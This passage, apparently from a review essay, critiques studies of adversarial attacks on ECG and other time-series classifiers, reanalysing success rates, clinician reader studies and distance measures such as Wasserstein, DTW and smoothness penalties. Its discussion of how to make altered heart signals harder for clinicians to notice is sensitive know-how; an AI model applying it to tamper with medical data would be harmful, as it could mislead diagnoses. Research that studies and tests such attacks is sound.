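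The accuracies give little support to the overlap explanation. The nearest-neighbour baseline is more accurate on ECG5000 than on ECG200 (92.5% against 88.0%), although the large normal class in ECG5000 makes high accuracy easier to reach. ECGFiveDays also fits the explanation poorly, since three of the four networks classify about 98% or more of its heartbeats correctly, but WPGD's best success rate was higher there than on ECG200. A better test would measure how far each heartbeat is from the nearest one with a different label, using the same distance as the attack.

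Signal length may matter too, since Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found short series harder to attack. WPGD's success rate rises with length, from 62% at 96 steps to 74% at 136 and 100% at 140, but the last two lengths are too close to explain the jump from 74% to 100%. The misprinted length of 160 makes this explanation look stronger than it is. Three datasets are too few to separate the effects of length, number of classes and overlap.

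### The comparison with L∞ PGD

Wang and colleagues also conclude that WPGD has a higher success rate than L∞ PGD at the same scale of perturbation. Because equal budgets in two different distances would be unfair, they took the largest L∞ change among the Wasserstein examples at each setting and used it as the budget for L∞ PGD. At a Wasserstein distance of 0.01, for instance, the L∞ budget was 0.2. WPGD succeeded more often in most of these comparisons.

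This way of matching the budgets favours L∞ PGD, because a single unusual heartbeat can set the budget for all the others. If 99 Wasserstein examples change no value by more than 0.05 and one changes a value by 0.2, L∞ PGD can change values by up to 0.2 in all 100 heartbeats. L∞ PGD also has no limit on Wasserstein distance.

The matched L∞ ball contains every adversarial example that WPGD found, so an ideal L∞ search would succeed on every heartbeat where WPGD did, and perhaps on more. When WPGD has the higher success rate, L∞ PGD must have missed successful perturbations within the ball. The higher rate shows that WPGD searched better than this version of L∞ PGD, but not that Wasserstein-bounded perturbations are more dangerous.

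The difference could arise because WPGD takes steps proportional to the gradient, while standard L∞ PGD uses only the gradient's signs. The choice of step mattered greatly in Hu and colleagues' attacks on digits. Running L∞ PGD with both kinds of step, and several random starts, would show whether WPGD still performs better.

Wang and colleagues plot three randomly selected heartbeats attacked by both methods at equal success rates, and WPGD's perturbations look smaller than those of the L∞ attack. A weak L∞ search could also contribute to this difference, because an attack that searches poorly needs a larger budget to reach a given success rate, which makes its perturbations look larger whatever distance it uses.

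WPGD had a better success rate than L∞ PGD but took longer. Wang and colleagues measured the average time per adversarial example for the CNN and the FCN on ECG200 and ECG5000. WPGD was slowest when the Wasserstein budget was much smaller than the L∞ budget. They say the search tended to become random in that case, even with the clipping step. Running L∞ PGD with extra starts, so that both attacks took equal time, would probably have narrowed the gap in success rates.

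### Success rates without a fixed budget

Wessell ran 48 experiments, one for each combination of three datasets, four networks and four distance functions: L2, L∞, Wasserstein and a mixture of L2 and Wasserstein. Each setting used 100 test heartbeats. The success rate rose with the weight c, which sets how strongly the attack prioritises changing the label over keeping the perturbation small. For most combinations, some value of c gave a 100% success rate.

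The main exception was the MLP on ECG5000, where the best rates were about 0.7 for L∞, 0.8 for L2 and 0.9 for Wasserstein. With 100 heartbeats per setting, the gap between 0.7 and 0.9 is too large to be chance, but each gap of 0.1 is borderline. The L∞ and L2 attacks reached these rates only at a weight of about 20, the highest Wessell tried. They might have succeeded more often with a higher weight or more than 50 iterations.

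Unlike WPGD, this attack has no budget, so it can replace the whole heartbeat with one that the network already assigns to the target class. Because such a heartbeat almost always exists, a success rate below 100% reflects the weight or the optimiser rather than the network's robustness. Comparing networks or distances also requires knowing how large the successful perturbations were.

The next table gives these sizes for ECG200 at success rates of roughly 90 to 95%. Each number comes from Wessell's L1 column, which appears to contain the average absolute change per time step. The last column shows the mixture with the smallest value.

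| Network | L2 attack | L∞ attack | Wasserstein attack | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.197 | 0.074 |
| FCN | 0.185 | 0.256 | 0.189 | 0.142 |
| MLP | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| ResNet | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.047 |

On ECG200, the L2 and L∞ attacks fooled the MLP with smaller perturbations than they needed for any other network. Wessell still calls the MLP the most difficult network to attack on every dataset, because attacking it required the highest weights.

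The two rankings can disagree because attacks with the same weight c can have different budgets. The attack multiplies c by a difference between the network's raw scores, which have no fixed scale. Suppose the correct label leads by 1.5 points in network A, and the attacker can reduce this lead by at most 3 points per unit of L2 change, so that a change of size 0.5 produces a tie. Network B is a copy of A with every score multiplied by ten, so it makes the same predictions and the same change produces a tie.

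The attack needs a very different weight c for each copy, however. For A, each unit of change adds 1 to the distance term and subtracts 3c from the other term, so the attack moves towards the target only if c exceeds 1/3. For B, c only has to exceed 1/30. At c = 0.1, the attack fools B but not A, although the two networks are equally robust.

This casts doubt on Wessell's suggestion that dropout made the MLP harder to fool. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting, and the other three networks don't use it. But the MLP is also the only one of the four without convolutional filters, and its raw scores may be on a smaller scale. One could separate these explanations by training the same MLP with and without dropout and comparing the smallest perturbations that fool each version.

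Wessell's Wasserstein values are small, which may also explain why attacks succeeded more often as the Wasserstein share of the mixture grew while c stayed fixed. A larger share would have reduced the total penalty and allowed larger changes.

Wessell concludes that mixtures may be best at combining high success with small perturbations. The ResNet results seem to support this, but they also give reason for caution. The mixture with a 75% Wasserstein share had an average L2 value of 0.006, while the attack designed to minimise L2 averaged 0.023. A well-tuned L2 attack should not have a much higher average L2 value than a mixture. Either its weight was poorly chosen, or a few very large perturbations dominate its average.

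Wessell's preliminary attacks on recordings of spoken digits succeeded less often, at most 69% of the time with L2 and 77% with Wasserstein. Wessell advises caution about these figures because other researchers had fooled a speech recogniser every time, and suggests the attack may have needed more tuning.

### Beyond single heartbeats

ECG5000 and ECGFiveDays each contain data from only one person, so success rates on them are weak evidence of how attacks would vary between patients. Larger collections include PTB-XL, which has 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. Each recording lasts 10 seconds and uses 12 leads, which show the heart's activity from different angles. Up to two cardiologists annotated each recording.

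The UCR datasets also leave out much of what makes an ECG hard to classify. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) relays the criticism that the archive's patterns are perfectly aligned, equal in length and always belong to a known class. A patient monitor has to find each beat and handle stretches of signal that fit no known class.

Cutting a recording into single beats also removes the intervals between them, which are essential for diagnosing irregular rhythms. Every beat in ECG5000 was then stretched or compressed to 140 steps, so one step lasts about 4.3 milliseconds in a beat of 0.6 seconds and 7.1 milliseconds in a beat of one second. If a Wasserstein budget over time is measured in steps, the same budget allows a longer shift in the slower beat.

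Choosing a few datasets can also mislead. Dau and colleagues show this with a deliberately silly method that deletes the first quarter of every series before comparing them. It lowers the baseline's error on 20 selected datasets, including ECG200 (from 12.0% to 11.0%) and ECGFiveDays (from 20.3% to 17.7%), but wins on only 19 of 85 datasets overall. Wang and colleagues had a good reason to select ECG datasets, but three are a narrow basis for a claim about univariate time series in general.

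The basic vulnerability extends beyond these experiments. Chen and colleagues attacked a heart-rhythm classifier that takes recordings of many beats. Gu and colleagues (2025) and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) report that PGD succeeded more often than WPGD on ECG200 and ECGFiveDays. But the datasets, networks and budgets differ, so these results aren't enough to rank the attacks.

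Longer recordings could make an attack easier or harder. A 10-second recording has many more values than a single beat, so an L∞ attacker can make more total change. But a classifier that relies on the intervals between beats may be unaffected by small changes in their shape. An attack on such a classifier might need to move peaks. The choice between L∞ and Wasserstein distance could therefore matter more than it does for single beats, but single-beat datasets can't test this.

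Success rates on undefended networks also don't carry over to defended ones. Fink and colleagues made their network more robust by training it on attacked signals, although those signals came from a particle accelerator. Wessell tested no defences but points out that several well-known ones fail against the strongest white-box attacks.

A weak search is especially misleading against a hardened network, because a tester could credit the defence for the attack's failures. Wu and colleagues' image experiments showed that an inexact projection can make a network seem more robust than it is. If an ECG classifier withstands WPGD, testers should therefore also attack it using an exact projection and several random starts, and record every success at smaller budgets.

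## Are the altered signals harder for people to notice?

A success rate depends only on the classifier, so it can't show whether a person would notice the change. Wang and colleagues conclude that WPGD's changes look more natural than those of L∞ PGD, but their main evidence is their own judgement of plots of three heartbeats. The plots show the original and both altered versions in different colours, so viewers know which curve is the original. Three heartbeats are also too few for a general conclusion. Wessell measured the perturbations with several distances and then asked medical professionals to judge the altered heartbeats.

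### Measuring each attack with several distances

Wessell compared attacks at success rates of roughly 90 to 95% and averaged only the examples that had fooled the network. These are the results for the CNN on ECG200:

| Attack | L2 | Wasserstein | DTW | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 4.4 | 0.214 |
| L∞ | 0.029 | 0.079 | 10.3 | 0.203 |
| Wasserstein | 0.079 | 0.006 | 12.4 | 0.566 |
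| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 6.5 | 0.280 |

DTW stretches signals in time to align them before comparing their values. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets a person walk along one curve and a dog along the other, if neither may turn back.

The Wasserstein attack has the smallest Wasserstein distance, whichever version the program computed, but the largest value in every other column. The Fréchet distance can't exceed the largest change to a single value, because it allows each point to be paired with the point at the same time step in the other signal. The Wasserstein attack's largest change therefore averaged at least 0.57, over half of the heartbeat's standard deviation. The attack also produced the largest Fréchet distance of Wessell's eight attacks for all 12 combinations of network and dataset.

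Some values in the L2 column are smaller than the Fréchet distance, so the column can't contain Euclidean lengths, which are never smaller. The values may be mean squared changes, which would fit the numbers. If so, the Wasserstein attack's perturbations were about 2.6 times as large as the L2 attack's in Euclidean length, not 6.6 times.

An attack tends to score best on the distance it minimises because it uses that distance to choose among the perturbations that work. Suppose that raising every value by 0.1 and moving a peak of height 2 by one step both fool a classifier. An L∞ attack selects the first, which has an L∞ size of 0.1 instead of 2. An attack that minimises the Wasserstein distance over time selects the second, which has a Wasserstein size of 2 instead of 465.6. Each attack produces the smaller perturbation by its own distance, regardless of which change a cardiologist would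 find more obvious.

A poorly tuned attack can score worse than another attack even on the distance it uses. The L2 attack had a lower L2 value than both the L∞ and Wasserstein attacks in only eight of the 12 combinations. It tied with the Wasserstein attack in one and had a higher value than the L∞ attack in three. Wessell acknowledges that some of the distances in these tables may have little to do with human perception.

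### Testing a distance on people directly

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether distances match human perception, without comparing attack success. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation of a photograph until they could just see a difference. If a distance matches perception, people should start to notice different kinds of perturbation at about the same value of that distance. The team tested ten kinds on each of three photographs and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed every attention check.

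No norm reliably matched what people noticed. On a photograph of a panda, the median L1 size at which people noticed a change was about 120 times as large for an FGSM perturbation as for scattered coloured dots. Whether people noticed a change also depended on its position, which no norm can reflect. When a perturbation altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, people noticed it at a median strength of 37 if the changes were around the eyes and 62 if they were scattered.

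The Wasserstein distance also failed, because people tolerated a much larger distance when every pixel changed than when only a small central rectangle did. But Sen and colleagues treated each image as a histogram and moved mass along a single dimension. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a distance based on movement through time. They tested only images, but the same procedure would work on ECGs, with readers strengthening an offset, a fast ripple or a shifted peak until they noticed it.

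### The reader study

Wessell recruited six medical professionals from Emory University Hospital with experience analysing ECGs. They judged 13 real heartbeats and 206 altered ones. (Wessell gives the total as 218, but the counts add up to 219.) The altered heartbeats came from seven attacks on three networks (MLP, FCN and ResNet) trained on ECG200 and ECG5000. Wessell chose them at attack success rates of 90 to 95%, except for the MLP on ECG5000, at 70%. Each heartbeat appeared on its own as a plain black line, and the professionals marked it as natural or computer generated.

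| Heartbeats | Judged natural | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attack | 72 | 180 | 40.0% |
| L∞ attack | 75 | 174 | 43.1% |
| Mixture, α = 0.1 | 76 | 180 | 42.2% |
| Mixture, α = 0.25 | 77 | 174 | 44.3% |
| Mixture, α = 0.75 | 78 | 180 | 43.3% |
| Mixture, α = 0.9 | 81 | 180 | 45.0% |
| Wasserstein attack | 77 | 168 | 45.8% |
| Real | 40 | 78 | 51.3% |

The Wasserstein attack fooled readers most often and the L2 attack least often, but none of the differences that Wessell tested was statistically significant. Wessell reports a "confidence level" of 0.2 that the L2 and Wasserstein results differ, and 0.29 for L2 against the mixture with α = 0.9. But these figures are p-values, which come to 0.19 and 0.29 when calculated from the published means and standard deviations. If the L2 and Wasserstein attacks were equally convincing, about one study in five would still show a gap at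 least this large. The gap is even weaker evidence than that suggests, because it is the largest of the 21 gaps between pairs of attacks.

The percentage of altered signals judged natural mostly rises with the Wasserstein share of the mixture, from 40.0% for pure L2 to 45.8% for pure Wasserstein. This trend is not statistically significant, since a standard trend test across the six groups gives a p-value of about 0.3, even when treating every judgement as independent.

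A more basic problem is that the readers could hardly tell real heartbeats from altered ones. They judged 51.3% of the real heartbeats and 43.4% of the altered ones natural, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.17). Since they also rejected almost half of the real heartbeats, this is weak evidence that the altered ones looked natural. One reader told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience of analysing single heartbeats.

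The six readers also seem to have agreed very little about which heartbeats looked natural. If each reader independently had a 43% chance of calling any heartbeat natural, the share of readers who did so would have a standard deviation of about 0.20 across heartbeats. It would be higher if some heartbeats looked clearly real and others clearly false. The actual standard deviations within the seven attacks ranged from 0.14 to 0.23 and averaged about 0.18, so most of the variation could come from guessing.

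The mix of heartbeats may have encouraged guessing. Only 6% of the heartbeats were real, but the readers called 44% of the full set natural, perhaps because they expected roughly equal numbers of real and altered ones.

### How many judgements would be enough?

The gap between the L2 and Wasserstein attacks was about six percentage points. To detect a real difference between 40% and 46%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a study needs

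n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.06² ≈ 1,065

independent judgements per attack, or about 2,130 in total. Wessell had 168 for one attack and 180 for the other. A study of that size would detect a real six-point difference only about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the attacks are equally noticeable.

Judgements by the same reader aren't independent, because some people are more suspicious than others. *DiffuSETS* (2025), which generates ECGs from clinical text, found that cardiologists differed in how many recordings they called artificial, apparently because they used different criteria. If each reader judges only one attack, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per reader and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same reader. With 50 judgements per reader and a correlation of 0.05,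 this factor is 3.45, so the study would need about 3,700 judgements per attack, from 74 readers.

Wessell showed every reader both attacks, which cancels out differences in how suspicious readers are overall. But one reader might be especially alert to jagged lines and another to slow drifts. With only six readers, those differences could decide the result, however many heartbeats each person judges. Judgements of the same heartbeat are also correlated, because some heartbeats look odd before any attack.

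### Clinician checks in other ECG studies

Two other studies tested altered ECGs on people and found much clearer differences, though neither tested a Wasserstein attack. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* used recordings of 9 to 60 seconds. For each of two attacks, it showed two clinicians 100 pairs, each containing an original recording and its altered version. On average, the clinicians picked out the altered recording in 95% of pairs for PGD and 62% for an attack with smoothed perturbations, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They would be expected to get these scores if they saw the alteration in 90% of the PGD pairs and 24% of the smoothed pairs, and guessed in the rest.

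The paper's claim that the smoothed examples are indistinguishable from the originals is too strong. The two clinicians were correct in 62% of 200 judgements, which would be very unlikely if they were guessing. One scored 65% and the other 59%, so the result isn't due to just one of them.

The smoothing step preserves the L∞ limit because a weighted average can't be larger than the largest value that goes into it. If the PGD examples in the test had the same limit as those from which the smoothed attack started, the two attacks differed greatly in visibility despite their equal L∞ limits, and a distance would need to capture that difference.

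The Wasserstein distance over time would not explain that difference either. For example, a square wave over 96 steps that switches between +0.1 and −0.1 every 12 steps has an L∞ of 0.1 and a Wasserstein distance of 57.6. Replacing each value next to a jump with the average of itself and its two neighbours leaves L∞ unchanged and lowers the Wasserstein distance only to 57.5. The smoothness measure of Chen and colleagues, the variance of the differences between neighbouring changes, falls to about a third of its original value. A distance that barely changes when sharp corners are smoothed could therefore fail to capture what made the PGD examples noticeable.

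Chen and colleagues tested their smoothness measure on 57 people without medical training, recruited online, who made 9,000 judgements in all. For each set, five people saw an original recording with two altered versions and chose the one closer to the original. They favoured the version that minimised the smoothness measure over the L2 version in 81% of 600 sets. They also favoured it in 60% of sets over a version that combined the smoothness measure with a small L2 term.

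The task probably contributed to this clear result. Readers can choose the closer of two curves without knowing what a natural heartbeat looks like, so they have less reason to guess. About 200 independent choices are enough to detect a 60:40 preference. However, closeness to the original is not the same as naturalness, and a doctor reading an ECG normally has no clean copy to compare it with.

Both studies also asked clinicians about diagnosis. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, clinicians placed the original and its smoothed version in the same class in an average of 246.5 out of 250 pairs. The cardiologists in Chen and colleagues' study never changed a diagnosis because of an attack. They noticed some of the subtle changes but, instead of suspecting an attack, thought they might be instrument noise. Clinicians can't give that answer if they are asked only whether a signal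 is natural or computer generated.

### A better test

A more informative study would start with recordings of several beats, in the format that clinicians normally read. Researchers would attack each original with every method at similar success rates, so that differences between patients affect all the methods equally. They would then show readers the altered version beside the original and ask how much it has been manipulated, as Wessell suggests for future work. Some pairs should be identical, to measure how often readers report changes that aren't there.

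A second task should show recordings one at a time, because this is closer to clinical practice. Half should be real, including some with ordinary baseline wander and muscle noise. The task could follow *PPGFlowECG* (2025), which generates ECGs from a pulse signal measured with light. Five cardiologists tried to tell 50 real recordings from 50 synthetic ones. In a separate task, they looked for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in 100 segments, half of which showed it. Their mean accuracy was 87% when they saw the pulse signal with a synthetic ECG and 89% when they saw it with a real one.

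A study should also ask about the diagnosis separately, because an altered recording can look realistic and still suggest a different disease. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to alter X-rays. Clinical interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of images in a test for one condition, but for only 73.8% when the test covered many diseases. On standard similarity scores, the altered images were closer to the originals than images altered with PGD were, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee an unchanged diagnosis. Pal and colleagues call for evaluation by more radiologists and a formal analysis of how well they agree.

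Some of those changed interpretations may not be caused by the attack. Xiong, Lee and Chan (2022), in *Deep Learning for Detecting and Locating Myocardial Infarction by Electrocardiogram*, note that ECG interpretations vary between readers and even for the same reader, and cite a specificity of only 51% for manual diagnosis of infarction, meaning that readers wrongly reported an infarction in about half of the people without one. A study of altered ECGs should therefore show readers some unaltered recordings twice. If readers change their diagnosis for 10% of these and 12% of the altered recordings, the attack accounts for only about two percentage points.

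## Do other distances suit time series better?

Wessell's readers gave no clear reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance, and the version computed over time assigns enormous distances to slow drifts. Researchers have proposed three main alternatives. Dynamic time warping (DTW) aligns two signals in time before comparing their values. Smoothness limits restrict how much a perturbation varies from one step to the next. Statistical limits keep quantities such as the mean close to their original values. Each corrects a fault of the Lp norms, but each also assigns zero size to some very large changes.

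### How DTW aligns two signals

DTW matches every time step of one signal with at least one step of the other and never goes backwards. One value can match several neighbouring values, which stretches or compresses time. For signals x and z of n steps each, the computation fills a table of costs:

C_(i,j) = |x_i − z_j| + min( C_(i−1,j−1), C_(i−1,j), C_(i,j−1) ).

Here C_(i,j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of x with the first j steps of z. The DTW distance is the last entry, C_(n,n). At the edges of the table, the minimum covers only the neighbours that exist.

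A four-step version of the moved peak has x = (0, 2, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 2, 0), which gives these costs:

| | z_1 = 0 | z_2 = 0 | z_3 = 2 | z_4 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x_2 = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x_3 = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x_4 = 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The peaks x_2 and z_3 have equal values and the smallest neighbouring entry is 0, so the total stays at 0. The best path runs through (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,4) and (4,4). It matches the single baseline value before the first peak with both baseline values before the second, and both baseline values after the first peak with the single one after the second. The DTW distance is therefore zero.

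The moved peak on the 96-step signal also has a distance of zero from the original, and so does a peak moved by 40 steps, as long as a baseline step remains on each side. This answers the complaint that norms exaggerate small shifts, but it ignores large shifts too. At 125 measurements per second, 40 steps last 0.32 seconds, and intervals between waves can matter for a diagnosis. A warping window, which forbids matches between points more than a set number of steps apart, helps only partly. With a window of three steps, moving the peak by three steps still gives a distance of zero, while moving it by four or more gives a distance of 4, the full L1 distance.

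DTW addresses the other complaints less well. On the flat test signal, the offset and the alternating pattern both have a DTW distance of 9.6 from the original, the same as under L1. On a slope, the offset can have a much smaller DTW distance because it resembles a shift in time. If a signal rises by 0.1 at every step, adding 0.1 to every value looks like starting one step earlier, and the DTW distance is only 0.2.

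DTW is also not a metric. A metric is zero only for identical signals and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third signal is never shorter than going directly. DTW breaks both rules. For example, the distance from (0, 1, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 2, 2) is 2, but the path through (0, 1, 2, 2) has length 0 + 1 = 1.

### Attacking along a random path

An attack could use DTW as its penalty, but the best alignment changes with the signal, so the attack would have to recompute the whole table in every iteration. The minimum in the recursion is also a problem for gradient methods. Soft-DTW is a differentiable approximation that solves this problem, but it still requires recomputing the table. Chen and colleagues measured 12.28 seconds of processor time per iteration with Soft-DTW, against 0.05 seconds with either L2 or their smoothness measure. At 300 iterations, one Soft-DTW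 attack would take about an hour of processor time. A typical recording in their data lasts 30 seconds and has 9,000 values, so the table has 81 million entries. The table for a 96-step heartbeat has only 9,216 entries, so speed is a much weaker objection for the UCR datasets.

DTW-AR, the attack of Belkhouja and colleagues, uses one random alignment path throughout. The DTW distance is the minimum distance over all paths, so an altered signal that is within the budget along this path is also within the DTW budget. For a 96-step heartbeat, a path through the alignment table has at most 191 entries.

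The chosen path also steers the attack towards a particular distortion. Measured along the path in the four-step example, the unaltered signal x is at distance 4 from itself, and the delayed copy is at distance 0 from x. Minimising this distance therefore encourages a delay. Other paths encourage other distortions, and Belkhouja and colleagues used different paths to produce varied examples from the same signal. Across five datasets, 96% to 98% of the examples had a DTW distance of more than 0.1 from every other example made from the same signal.

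When a path strayed far from the diagonal of the table, the altered signal no longer resembled the original, so Belkhouja and colleagues excluded the outer corners. They needed this rule because a low alignment cost doesn't guarantee a similar-looking signal.

With full access to the network, DTW-AR reached a success rate of 1 on all five datasets, meaning that every input received the wrong label the attacker chose, whichever label that was. But these rates are little evidence of how well DTW works as a budget, because the attack adds the distance to its loss as a penalty, as Wessell's attacks do, and the printed algorithm does not enforce a limit.

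The penalty itself is weaker than it looks. It has the form

α_1 · (cost along the random path) − α_2 · (cost along the diagonal),

where the diagonal compares values at the same time step. The second term rewards distance from the original in the ordinary sense, to find attacks that a Euclidean search would miss. Belkhouja and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 in their attack experiments. In the four-step example, the first altered value appears once in each cost, so its two contributions cancel. The attacker could raise this value by 100 without changing the penalty, although the DTW distance would then be at least 100. The upper bound on DTW holds only for the first term. To interpret the success rates, a reader would need the DTW distance of each successful example.

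Belkhouja and colleagues also argue that the bound is tight. According to their theorem, once the attack has minimised the cost along its random path, this path is the best alignment and its cost equals the DTW distance. A two-step signal is a counterexample. Let x = (0, 1), and let the path match the first altered value with both original values and the second altered value with the second original value. The lowest possible cost along this path is 1, which the altered signal (0.5, 1) achieves, but the DTW distance between this signal and x is 0.5. In their ECG200 experiment, the best alignment did converge on the random path. The second term of the penalty may explain this, since with equal weights it favours altered signals such as (1, 1), for which the two costs are equal.

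### Does a small DTW distance preserve the true label?

The main theoretical argument for DTW-AR is that a DTW budget allows every signal that the same squared Euclidean budget allows, plus others. This is true because the diagonal is one of the available paths. Belkhouja and colleagues infer that DTW has an "appropriate bias" for time series. However, the larger set still has the class overlap on WISDM and may add more signals whose true label has changed.

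Their other evidence is a two-dimensional map of the SC dataset, in which the classes form tighter groups under DTW than under Euclidean distance. Such a map can only approximate the original distances, and it covers one dataset. Their classification results are a more direct check, because if DTW kept the classes apart, a test signal's nearest training signal under DTW would usually have the same label.

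| Dataset | Nearest neighbour by DTW | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | 38% | 40% |
| Epilepsy | 56% | 95% |
| ERing | 85% | 94% |
| Heartbeat | 63% | 70% |
| RacketSports | 75% | 86% |

On the Epilepsy dataset, 44% of test signals were closest under DTW to a training signal with a different label, even though the network could tell the classes apart. These signals have several channels, and this result doesn't show whether the neighbours were within an attack budget. Still, it is evidence against the idea that DTW neighbours generally share a label. To compare distances fairly, a tester could find the budget at which each attack succeeds on 90% of signals, then count how many real signals from other classes lie within it.

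Adversarial training provides some evidence for DTW. Training on DTW-AR examples with their original labels raised accuracy on unaltered Heartbeat signals from 70% to 75%, which would be surprising if many of those labels were wrong. The AtrialFibrillation result is harder to interpret. After this training, the network classified 82% of DTW-AR examples correctly but only 42% of unaltered signals, so it may have learned to recognise traces of the attack that reveal the original label. Belkhouja and colleagues' main tests of the trained networks used attacks that had fooled the original network. A stronger test would use new attacks designed against each trained network.

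### Limits on roughness

Smoothness limits address the square waves and sawtooth patterns that attacks based on gradient signs leave in a signal. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, start from an attack that balances the change in the classifier's output against the L2 size of the perturbation. They then add the penalty

λ · ( |δ_2 − δ_1| + |δ_3 − δ_2| + ... + |δ_n − δ_(n−1)| ).

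The sum in brackets is the perturbation's total variation, which is the total amount it rises and falls. The alternating pattern of ±0.1 has 95 jumps of 0.2 each, for a total of 19. The offset is constant, so its total variation is zero. The lone spike rises by 0.1 and falls by 0.1, for a total of 0.2.

This is the reverse of the ordering under the Wasserstein distance over time, which is far larger for the offset. The Wasserstein distance sums the absolute running totals of δ, while total variation sums its absolute differences, and taking differences undoes taking running totals. During a slow drift, the running totals grow while the differences stay small. During a fast oscillation, positive and negative values cancel in the running totals, but the differences are large. The ordering also reverses for delayed peaks. Delaying the peak that rises over ten steps and falls over ten gives a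 total variation of 0.8, a tenth of the value for the one-step peak, but a Wasserstein distance ten times as large.

Total variation doesn't help with sharp shifts. Moving the narrow peak gives a distance of 8, whether it moves by one step or 40, while deleting it gives a distance of only 4.

It also doesn't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual climb. A perturbation that rises from −0.1 to +0.1 has a total variation of 0.2 whether it takes one step or ten. The penalty therefore discourages repeated jumps but still allows a square wave with only a few. Chen and colleagues' measure, the variance of the differences between neighbouring changes, penalises a sudden jump more than a gradual climb. Because it squares the differences, spreading the same rise over ten steps reduces the measure to about a tenth.

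*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* builds smoothness into the attack instead of penalising roughness. The attack adjusts a hidden perturbation, smooths it with five bell-shaped weighted averages that span 5 to 19 time steps, and adds the mean of the five results to the signal. The gradient passes through the smoothing, so the attack searches for a perturbation that still works after smoothing. Away from the ends of the signal, these averages would shrink an alternating pattern of ±0.1 to about ±0.004 and leave a constant offset of 0.1 unchanged. The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

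Neither penalty is enough on its own, because a constant offset of any height scores zero on both. A straight-line tilt also scores zero on Chen and colleagues' measure, since the differences between its neighbouring points are all equal. A score of zero therefore implies a constant perturbation only for total variation, although Chen and colleagues write that it does for their measure too. Pialla and colleagues keep an L2 term in the loss, which limits offsets and tilts. Chen and colleagues instead keep the mean of the altered signal at 0 and its variance at 1, so that rescaling the input doesn't remove the attack.

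Slow perturbations also have to work after passing through the filters in ECG devices. In a second attack, Chen and colleagues removed frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequency, and required the perturbation to work from a random starting point in the recording. The average success rate was above 97% for every pair of original and target labels. To achieve this, they set a minimum size for the perturbation, so the result doesn't show that such an attack can also be subtle.

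### What smoothness costs the attacker

Smoothness made attacks less successful in Pialla and colleagues' experiments. They attacked a network called InceptionTime on 128 UCR datasets, and the attack without the smoothness penalty had a higher success rate on almost all of them. On the two datasets where they varied λ, a stronger penalty lowered the success rate. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' smooth attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time for every pair of labels, compared with 95% to 100% for the L2 attack. Their recordings are much longer, so a perturbation can change slowly between measurements and still vary within each heartbeat.

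The evidence that smoothness hides an attack varies in quality. *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks* (2022), the conference paper that introduced the penalty, reports that smooth perturbations are harder to see. Pialla and colleagues illustrate this with a signal from the Beef dataset. They judged the smooth perturbation to be the only one a viewer would not notice, even though it had the largest L2 size of those they plotted. The example shows a clear mismatch between norm and appearance, but it rests on one chosen signal and the team's own judgement. Stronger evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose online viewers preferred smooth perturbations.

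Pialla and colleagues also trained a small network to tell altered signals from originals. Its accuracy was 62.0% for the iterated sign attack BIM and 54.5% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower accuracy on the smooth attack supports their argument, but the test isn't demanding, since the detector does poorly even on BIM's sawtooth patterns.

Pialla and colleagues also tested whether the smooth attack changed the true label, by comparing the label of each signal's nearest neighbour under DTW before and after the attack. In most of the roughly 20 datasets they tried, the neighbour's label usually stayed the same. In three, the nearest neighbours of all the altered signals belonged to one class. They conclude that the true labels changed in these three, but the perturbations may instead have been so large that the altered signals no longer resembled any class. The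 test also can't detect a change of diagnosis that depends on timing, because DTW would remove the timing difference when aligning the signals.

Roughness measures can also underestimate an isolated kink. The lone spike's total variation is about a hundredth of the alternating pattern's, because the spike changes only one value. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) shows an ECG200 heartbeat in which a single altered value stands out plainly. Also limiting the largest difference between the changes at neighbouring time steps would control such kinks.

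### Limits on statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, argue that people often understand time series through summary statistics rather than raw values. A limit based on such statistics might require the mean and variance of the altered signal to stay within set tolerances of the originals. Their attack, TSA-STAT, uses gradient descent to minimise a combined loss that penalises changes in these features and failure to reach the target label.

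TSA-STAT also replaces the usual addition of δ with a polynomial,

x_adv = a_0 + a_1·x + a_2·x² + ...,

where each coefficient can take a different value at each time step. Ordinary addition is the case where a_0 = δ, a_1 = 1 and all the other coefficients are zero. Belkhouja and Doppa report a proof that polynomials expand the space of valid attacks. For a single signal, this can only be true if δ has a separate limit, because any altered signal equals the original plus some δ. Polynomials offer more when an attacker applies the same coefficients to many signals, since the change can then depend on each signal's values.

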